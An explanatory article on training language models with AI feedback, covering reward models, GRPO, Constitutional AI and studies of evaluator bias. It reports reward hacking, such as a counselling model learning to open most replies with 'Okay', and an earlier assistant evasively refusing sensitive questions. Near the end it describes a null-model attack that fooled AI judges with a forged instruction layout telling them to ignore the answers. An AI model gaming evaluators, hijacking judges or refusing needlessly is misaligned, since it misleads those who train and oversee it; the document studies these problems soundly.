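# Training AI models on feedback from other AI models, and the problem of rewarding wording over substance

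## How does one AI model's judgement train another?

Training on AI feedback is a way of improving a language model by having a second AI model judge its answers. The first model answers a large set of prompts, the second compares or scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make it more likely to write answers like those rated highly. Developers use this method mainly for conversation, advice, creative writing and other open-ended tasks. In mathematics or programming, a short program can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code through tests, but no such program exists for advice.

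Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. An *AI evaluator* is any other model whose verdicts train or grade the policy. Some evaluators are *judges*, general-purpose language models prompted to return a choice, a score or a yes/no verdict. Others are *reward models*, which developers train on many comparisons between answers to give each answer a single number. Usage in the field is looser. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, count both kinds as reward models and call the ones that write text "generative".

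A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text, so at this stage it continues a text instead of replying to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then continued with scraps of web text about federal funds and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. In part of that further training, the model learns to imitate good answers token by token. Later training uses judgements of whole answers, which, as Lambert points out, also show the model which kinds of answer to avoid.

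In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established form of this training, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A *preference label* records which answer the labeller judged better. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the labels. The term comes from the AI company Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. Much of the interest in RLAIF is due to its lower price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, and one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

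The two methods are similar because even in RLHF, a model rather than a person normally grades the policy's answers during training. This reward model is fitted to human labels, so the policy learns from a machine's approximation of human judgement.

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose the prompt is "The leaves of my basil are turning yellow. What should I do?" The policy picks each token partly at random, so it can produce a different answer each time it is given the same prompt. Say it writes four answers. The evaluator gives each one a number, the reward, and the algorithm uses the four rewards to update the policy.

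In a real run, this happens to many prompts at once. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor for 200 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt. That makes roughly 100,000 answers, more than most teams of psychologists could score.

Developers have three main ways of turning an AI judge's verdict into a reward. The oldest uses preference labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a judge instructions, a text, two candidate answers and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They then read the probabilities that the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, which carries more information than a bare choice. Because the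 order of the answers can sway a judge, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on the labels, and this model, rather than the judge, scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

A reward model is usually itself a language model with one small addition, a layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. To fit that number to preference labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength *r*, and that the probability of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

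$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, because e⁻¹ is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the preferred answer. This loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower, which leads to a larger correction. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of only about 0.4.

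The formula does not fix the absolute level of the rewards, as Liu and colleagues note, so adding 100 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged. It also does not include the reason for a preference. If labellers tend to pick the longer or friendlier of two answers, a reward model can fit their labels by rewarding length or friendliness.

A reward model can also become less reliable during training. It typically learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, and as training changes the policy, its new answers look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Their alternative, direct RLAIF, uses no reward model. Instead, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the rating serves as the reward. To calculate it, they averaged all ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so that a judge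 with 50% on 7 and 50% on 8 yields 7.5. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. This saves the work of collecting labels and training a reward model, but it also means that any quirk of the judge affects the policy directly.

A judge can also work from a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one, and its verdicts add up to the reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its criteria include whether the answer contains exactly five distinct artefacts, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the language is informative and engaging. Counting artefacts leaves the judge little latitude, but deciding whether the language is engaging leaves it nearly as much as giving an overall score would.

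Preference labels can also train the policy directly, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under the starting model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives DPO from the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### From a score to an update

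Suppose the evaluator gave the four basil answers scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. The next step often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's mean score, which is 7 here. The differences, −1, 0, 0 and +1, are the answers' *advantages*. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the answer with +1 more probable and the answer with −1 less probable. The two answers with 0 have no effect on the update. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities.

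The original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is about 0.71 here, so ±1 becomes ±1.41. Baldo and colleagues leave this division out. With it, scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 would also produce ±1.41, so a difference of a tenth of a point would move the policy as much as a full point, whether it reflected better advice or a friendlier opening. Lambert describes the same bias in tasks with right and wrong answers, where the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

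Only differences within the group count, so an evaluator's overrating of a habit has no effect when all four answers share the habit or none of them does. *RePO* (2025), a proposal for modifying GRPO, notes that if all the answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the learning signal disappears. The overrating matters when the answers differ in the habit, for example when one opens with a compliment and the other three do not.

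GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage when the evaluator scores the answer as a whole. If the answer that scored 8 begins with a compliment and goes on to good advice, the update makes both more likely, even if the advice alone earned the score. Over many prompts, the increases and decreases in compliments cancel out, provided that compliments and scores are unrelated. If the evaluator adds even a small bonus for compliments, the updates make them more likely on average, and the effect accumulates.

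Left alone, the process can carry a policy a long way from where it began. Lambert lists some of the places it can end up: repeated text, switches from one language to another, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and leads to badly wrong answers. Developers therefore often subtract a drift penalty from the evaluator's score:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

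The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and the weight λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Developers estimate the divergence from answers that the policy writes. They take the natural logarithm of the probability the policy now gives an answer and subtract the logarithm of the probability the starting model gives it. For an answer that has become ten times as likely, the difference is 2.3. If λ is 0.1, that answer loses 0.23 points.

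According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026. But *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), which studies training on answers that a program can check, reports that many implementations of GRPO set the penalty's weight to zero.

The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not the quality of its answers. It is largest for text that the starting model would almost never have written, which makes it a sensible guard against gibberish. It is much smaller for stock politeness. If the starting model opened 5% of its answers with a compliment, opening all of them that way makes the compliment 20 times as likely. With λ at 0.1, that adds a penalty of about 0.3 points per answer. If the evaluator gives half a point for compliments, the policy's net score still rises.

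### Wording and substance

*Reward hacking* occurs when the evaluator's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or declines. This can happen without any intention by the policy, because training reinforces whatever outputs score higher.

Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model using a reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When this reward model was the only source of reward, the score it gave the counselling model kept rising over the 200 training steps. On MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, the counselling model's score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. Over the same run, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Baldo and colleagues observe that an opening "Okay" is harmless in a single reply but becomes a problem when most replies start that way.

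An opening like that belongs to an answer's *wording*, meaning whatever can change while the answer's claims, reasoning and usefulness stay the same. *Substance* is the rest. Here are two possible answers to the basil question, one of them warm:

> What a thoughtful question! It's wonderful that you care so much about your basil. Yellow leaves can have many causes, but with a little patience and attention I'm sure you'll have it thriving again in no time.

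The other is plain:

> The most likely cause is too much water. Push a finger into the soil and water only when the top two centimetres are dry. Check that the pot has drainage holes.

Apart from compliments and encouragement, the warm answer's only content is that yellow leaves can have many causes. Adding or removing a "Good luck!" would not change the plain answer's value to the plant's owner. If the warm answer scored 8 and the plain answer 6, the GRPO arithmetic would be the same as before, with +1 for the compliments and −1 for the advice, and the policy would become a little less likely to tell anyone to check the soil.

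Wording and substance are not always this easy to separate. Lambert compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run, picking the one or two points that people should remember, and rest. Many people in that state would probably want the warmer reply. It is also more specific, so a preference for it could be based on the tone, the advice or both. A reward model cannot learn the reason from a label that records only which reply was preferred.

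In some tasks, tone affects how useful a reply is. MindEval gives counsellors separate scores for clinical accuracy, the therapeutic relationship and the quality of communication. A correct assessment in a cold voice may leave a distressed patient less willing to go on talking. Warmth is therefore part of the substance in counselling, whereas in the basil answer it is wording. An evaluator always told to ignore tone would grade the gardening advice correctly but misjudge the counselling.

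## How well do AI labels replace human ones?

When Anthropic first trained an assistant on AI labels, in 2022, it used them only to judge which answers were harmful, while people still judged which were helpful. In later experiments, researchers replaced all the human labels, and human raters liked the resulting models about as much as models trained on human labels. It is less clear how much the labels themselves contributed, because in many of these experiments the judge was a much stronger model than the one being trained.

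### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make Anthropic's assistant less evasive. The previous version often answered sensitive questions with canned lines such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who labelled its answers had tended to reward evasion. The team wanted the new assistant to engage with such questions and explain any refusals. They also wanted to be able to change the goal of training by editing a few sentences, called the constitution, instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. The constitution had 16 short principles about harm for each of two training stages, and the team says it chose them in an ad hoc way.

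In the first stage, the team took a model they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The team then instructed the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, the model advised against hacking. The team repeated this critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time.

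The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did nearly as well when they revised without a critique. The team then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The judge's probabilities for A and B became a soft label. One of the principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A judge that follows this principle will favour a friendly tone, whatever other biases it has.

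Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the judge's probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 pushes the gap between two rewards towards 4.6, and policies trained on such labels came to give more extreme responses. The team got better results by restricting every label to between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to about 0.4.

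The last two steps, training a reward model and then reinforcement learning, were the same as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than two fifths of the labels. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. A language model generated the other 140,335 harmful prompts.

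To test the result, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn. The team used about 18,000 of these choices to calculate Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The models trained on AI labels scored higher for harmlessness than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. They were almost never evasive, but with too much training they began to add stock reassurances to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

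The models in this test differed in more than the source of their labels. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer a reply that explained itself over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the rival models were collected before that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Only the AI-labelled models had gone through the critique and revision stage. Some of their lead may therefore reflect better instructions and a better starting point.

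### Human and AI labels head to head

Two years later, Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more direct comparison on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they took existing human preference labels and had PaLM 2 L, the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. Both copies started from a supervised baseline, a version of PaLM 2 XS that had learned only by imitation.

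Three human raters judged each of about 2,000 test cases, ranking the answers for the first two tasks and marking each reply harmless or harmful for the third. Both kinds of training made answers longer, and raters often prefer longer answers, so the team also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

| Raters' verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
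| Same, at equal length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply better than the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, at equal length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Same, at equal length | 91% | 78% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, the model trained on AI labels tied with the one trained on human labels on summaries (preferred 50% of the time) and helpful replies (52%), and clearly won on harmlessness. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging just over 160 characters against 132. Correcting for length barely changes the comparison between the two trained models, but it removes more than half of each one's margin over the baseline at summarising. The team acknowledges that this correction is only an estimate, because it relies on a fitted curve relating length to preference.

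Models with equal scores could also have different faults. In the summaries the team read, the human-labelled model sometimes invented details, such as an age that wasn't in the post. The AI-labelled model wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question that wasn't in the posts. A blind check of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no statistically significant difference between the two models.

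Labels from a weak judge worked surprisingly well. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human labellers on only 62.7% of summary pairs, where guessing would give 50%, against 78% for PaLM 2 L. In 56% of cases it chose the same position again after the team swapped the two summaries. Yet raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on its labels to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. The soft labels may explain part of this. If a judge gives 90% to the second answer in both orders, the average is 50%, and a label of 50% only trains the reward model to score the two alike. Many of the small judge's errors would then have weakened the training signal rather than reversed it.

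Direct RLAIF, in which the judge's own rating is the reward, did even better with the same small judge. Raters preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, or 65% at equal length. In a direct comparison, they preferred its summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were the same model with identical parameters, and training still produced replies that raters preferred 66% of the time.

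### The objection from a stronger teacher

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues suggested that many reported gains from AI feedback might come simply from using a stronger model in the second step of training, rather than from learning by preference. Developers of open models usually began with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by an AI "teacher", often OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then collected preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. If GPT-4's greater ability explains the gains, a developer could skip the labels and train the policy to imitate GPT-4's answers from the start.

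To find out, the team took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used them to train several open models in three ways. One set of models imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. A second set went through the full procedure, imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learning from GPT-4's labels on the other 90% by direct preference optimization. A third set imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

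For nearly every model, preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. Imitating GPT-4 matched or beat preference training in every case. When the team used GPT-4 as both teacher and judge, preference training added little or nothing. They found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude. A smaller trial with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gained at most 3.4 points, which the team attributes partly to its limited computing budget.

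The likely reason is that a judge can only choose among the answers it receives. In the standard procedure, one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the policy, so the labels could never favor an answer as good as GPT-4's own. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions ranked by quality. A strong teacher's actions cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Half a million correct comparisons between the student's own actions improve the student, but it still ends up well short of a student that has copied the teacher, because its samples contain almost no excellent actions to reinforce.

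In a further experiment, the choice of base model made far more difference than the choice of training pairs, which suggests that better pairs are not always enough. Llama 7B, a weak base model, won 45.0% of its comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 47.6% after training on pairs built from the answers of the stronger Mistral 7B. Mistral won 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's.

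These results undercut claims that AI feedback alone made open models much better at following instructions. They are weaker evidence against the finding that AI labels can replace human ones. Lee and colleagues used the same pairs for both kinds of label, so any limit on the quality of the candidate answers applied equally to both. They also got an improvement when the judge was identical to the starting policy, which a stronger teacher cannot explain. They did not test the simpler alternative of training a small model to imitate PaLM 2 L's own summaries.

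The evidence for this objection also has a weakness. GPT-4 or Claude graded every model, using the same instructions as in the labelling. Sharma and colleagues reasonably expected this to favour the models trained on those labels, which makes the success of imitation more striking. But it could equally favour models that had learned to write like the grader. Without human raters, it is hard to tell whether higher scores reflect better answers or a closer match to GPT-4's style.

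Sharma and colleagues accept that RLHF improves on imitation of human-written answers, and suggest that this is because people are better at recognising a good answer than at writing thousands of them. The summarising experiment fits that explanation, since raters preferred each trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 80% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also expect AI feedback to work if the pairs include good enough answers and the labels are accurate, and they see a use for it in teaching safe behaviour, which their test of instruction-following did not cover.

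The objection also changes the cost comparison. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labeling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a human. The AI figure covers two passes through GPT-4, one for each order of the summaries, with about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of reasoning in each. The human figure is a commercial rate for reading 304 words and leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write one, but Sharma and colleagues point out that choosing can take a language model more work than writing, because it has to process two whole answers first. If a strong model can write an answer for less than it costs to compare two weaker ones, a low price per label is a weak reason to buy labels.

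### Where AI and human labels disagree

With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labeller on 78% of summary pairs, 72% of harmlessness pairs and 69% of helpfulness pairs. Agreement was lowest for general helpfulness in conversation, where developers have the fewest other ways to check an answer. Changing the prompt usually shifted these rates by one or two percentage points, but adding eight worked examples cut agreement on summaries to about 70%.

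An earlier estimate put agreement between human labellers on the summary data at 73% to 77%. The AI judge's 78% agreement with human labellers is similar, but the comparison probably favours the judge. Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, and those are likely to be easier.

The labellers were also not specialists, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an AI judge would agree with a doctor or a lawyer. Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they think trained human experts should remain the standard.

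An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the disagreements favor one kind of answer. Suppose a judge disagrees with the human choice in 31 of 100 pairs, for an agreement rate of 69%. If it picks the longer answer in about half of those 31, its errors have little effect on how the reward model treats length. If it picks the longer answer in 28 of them, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

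### Mixing the two kinds of label

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries and found no gain. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Both sets of labels covered the same pairs, so the AI labels mostly duplicated the human ones, with more errors.

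A more selective approach is to use the AI labels where they are probably right and spend human effort on the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the result. They then measured how much higher this reward model scored the labelled winner of each pair than the loser. A small or negative gap marks a label as suspect, because it doesn't fit the general pattern of the others. Where the reward model strongly favoured the labelled loser, they reversed the label without human review, and they sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that looked safest. After a few rounds, they used the last reward model to relabel the whole collection.

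The human answers came from two existing collections, one of conversations and one of Reddit summaries. With human labels for 6% of the conversation pairs, the reward model agreed with people on 89.6% of new pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summary pairs, it agreed on 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less, and without any human labels the procedure stayed at about 75% however often the team repeated it. The 89.6% and 88.0% are far above the 72% to 79% that Lee and colleagues got from reward models trained entirely on human labels from the same sources, so the two teams probably prepared their test data differently.

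The advantage carried over when Xu and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a supervised baseline. On conversations, the model trained on AI labels alone won 49.2% of the time, no better than the baseline. The model trained on a full set of human labels won 55.7%, and the one from the mixed procedure won 58.1%. The team attributes the mixed procedure's lead over full human labeling to its filtering, which also removes careless human labels. Because the grader was another AI model, the comparison would be worth repeating with human graders.

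The procedure finds labels that conflict with the judge's other labels, whether or not those labels are wrong, so it can miss errors the judge makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers plain gardening advice but once picks the warm, empty answer to the basil question. The reward model will favour the plain answer, and the odd label will stand out. If GPT-4o nearly always picks warm, empty answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too, the gap will be large and positive, and the pair won't be flagged for human review. Xu and colleagues also ask people to check a sample of the safest-looking labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a judge that has broadly misunderstood the task.

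Another way to use human labels is to give them to the AI judge. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle personal information, two to six people compare a pair of sample answers to each training prompt. They record which answer they prefer, whether either one leaks something sensitive or leaves out something the task needs, and why. In one version of the reward, the judge is given these notes when it compares the policy's new answers to the same prompt. It scores each pair from −2 to +2, and an answer's reward is its average margin over the others, so margins of +2, +1 and −1 give about 0.67. Another version trains the judge on the notes first, then has it score new answers without them.

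### Developers' practice in 2025 and 2026

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI, a company that publishes open reward models, combined human and AI labels. The company started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources. Over eight rounds, people checked a small share of them, and a group of language models labelled a larger share, using prompts that included similar pairs people had already labelled. The rounds concentrated on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. After about a million pairs, the human work stopped, and reward models and language models filtered the rest. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

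The team tested each part of the method separately in a single round, using average scores on a set of reward-model benchmarks. Filtering the data with language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI filtering, at little extra cost. Language models had originally labelled many of the public pairs, and adding 12 million of them unfiltered did not improve the reward model.

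The value of human labels depended on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators raised the score by 0.4 points when they worked only from the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for. The gain was 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run any code with a language model, and allowed them to consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves. Unaided human impressions were thus worth little more than AI filtering in this setting, and most of the benefit came from checking.

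Anthropic, too, still trains with AI-generated rankings. In *Claude's new constitution*, it traces its current methods to 2023, when it first used Constitutional AI on its Claude models. It adds that Claude now uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations, responses in line with the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. Each ranking provides several preference labels, since putting three answers in order settles three pairwise comparisons.

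Anthropic's constitution has changed a good deal since the 16 principles of 2022. A Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with biological weapons. The report also lists helpfulness among the core priorities, next to safety and ethics. A model that ranks answers under this constitution therefore has to judge not only harm but also helpfulness, which the original method left to people. Anthropic lets anyone use *Claude's Constitution* (2026) without permission, so other developers can give it to their own AI judges.

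## What kinds of wording do AI evaluators overrate?

Researchers test which features of an answer an evaluator overrates by giving it fixed answers that differ in only one respect, before any policy trains on its verdicts. In tests from 2024 and 2025, evaluators gave too much credit to length, formatting, jargon, confident phrasing, flattery and broad, generic statements. The leading evaluators of 2026 now mark padding down, but on average irrelevant features sway them about as easily as they swayed GPT-4o.

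### How a counterfactual test works

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that usually picks the longer one may have a good reason. A counterfactual test removes that reason by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same. For example, the plain answer to the basil question attributes the problem to overwatering, and a second version gives the same advice but opens with "What a thoughtful question!" Over many such pairs, a judge unaffected by compliments should pick each version about half the time. If it picks the complimentary version in 80 out of 100 pairs, it is rewarding the compliment.

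A harder test adds the feature to a worse answer. Suppose a second answer wrongly advises watering the basil more, and the judge picks the plain answer over it. The tester then adds the compliment to the wrong answer and asks again. If the judge now prefers the wrong answer, the compliment has outweighed the error. This test shows whether a preference is strong enough to override a real difference in quality, whereas pairs with equal content can reveal a slight preference.

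The harder test can mislead if the judge dislikes the feature, because adding it to the worse answer then makes the right verdict easier. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found this problem when they added invented citations to answers judged by typed decision models, a new kind of evaluator that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models were avoiding citations, so a test with citations only on the worse answers would have made them look like better judges.

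The rewriting can also change more than intended. A language model usually does it, and while adding a compliment it may drop a fact or tidy up a clumsy sentence. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) alters one short answer in seven ways, for example by putting "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that" in front of a statement about a man lying on moss. In a human evaluation, the versions rewritten by a model were not measurably better or worse than the original. Lukassen and colleagues did not run such a check themselves, which makes some of their results harder to interpret.

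### Style against correctness in 2024

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined how AI judges combine several criteria into one verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model. They instructed the judge to also give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over four judges, models' style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

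The correlation alone is weak evidence that style drove the verdicts. The same judge supplied both scores, so it may have rated an answer's style highly because it already preferred the answer. In a second experiment, the team changed all of the top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and measured how much of its benchmark score the model lost. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, and making the wording bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

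Most people would mark down sarcasm too, so the 13% is more worrying than the 96%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that may not have noticed many of the errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) would call that a judgement error, and reserves the word "bias" for verdicts that shift with features irrelevant to the task. The effect on a policy in training is much the same, because it is penalised only a little for errors and much more for brevity.

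Newer evaluators can penalize errors heavily. When Lukassen and colleagues introduced a flaw into the reasoning of the better of two answers to a maths or science question, a typical typed decision model lowered its probability for that answer by 83 percentage points. This test was easier than detecting a single altered fact in a long answer, because the flaw was in the argument itself and the questions had definite solutions.

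*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as proof that AI judges are easily swayed. It tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, the null model won 86.5% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length. The best verified score for a real model was 57.5%. The correction raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% because its answer was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

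The null model won with a constant answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. The answer included an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two identical answers, and the team had labelled the empty ones so that this choice counted as a win for the null model. The forged layout alone had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8%, and adding a string of near-gibberish, which the team found by random search, raised that to 86.5%.

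Before this attack, Zheng and colleagues tried submitting the same answer to every question, written to persuade the judge. One version used tick marks to claim that it was accurate, relevant and complete. These answers won less than 1% of comparisons, so GPT-4 rejected self-praise when no actual answer came with it. The attack is therefore good evidence that text in an answer can hijack a judge, but poor evidence that judges favor pleasant wording.

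### Five features, with people for comparison

Sarcasm and forged instructions are rare in ordinary answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that language models produce all the time:

- Length, meaning more words for the same content.
- Structure, mainly lists in place of prose.
- Jargon, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about exercise and blood pressure.
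- Sycophancy, here agreeing with the user and echoing their language.
- Vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

They used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific.

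GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The test compared only the two rewrites, so that both versions carried the side effects of rewriting. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a judge's preference for its own style could not favour either.

The team gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection of preference pairs, and to three judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human verdict.

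The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. An evaluator that seems almost indifferent to a feature can still overrate it, if people usually dislike that feature. The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models were close to that, but the three judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

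Across the five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models conflicted with it in about 15% of pairs for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. One of the vagueness questions was about research on clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is ambiguous. People preferred an answer that discussed particular kinds of model and how to train them. The preference model chose one that listed headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under each.

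The human verdicts also have weaknesses. For vagueness, the three raters were members of the research team. For the other features, the team recruited raters online, who often disagreed with one another. The team scored agreement as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote, so three people choosing between the answers by coin flip would average 75%. The online raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy.

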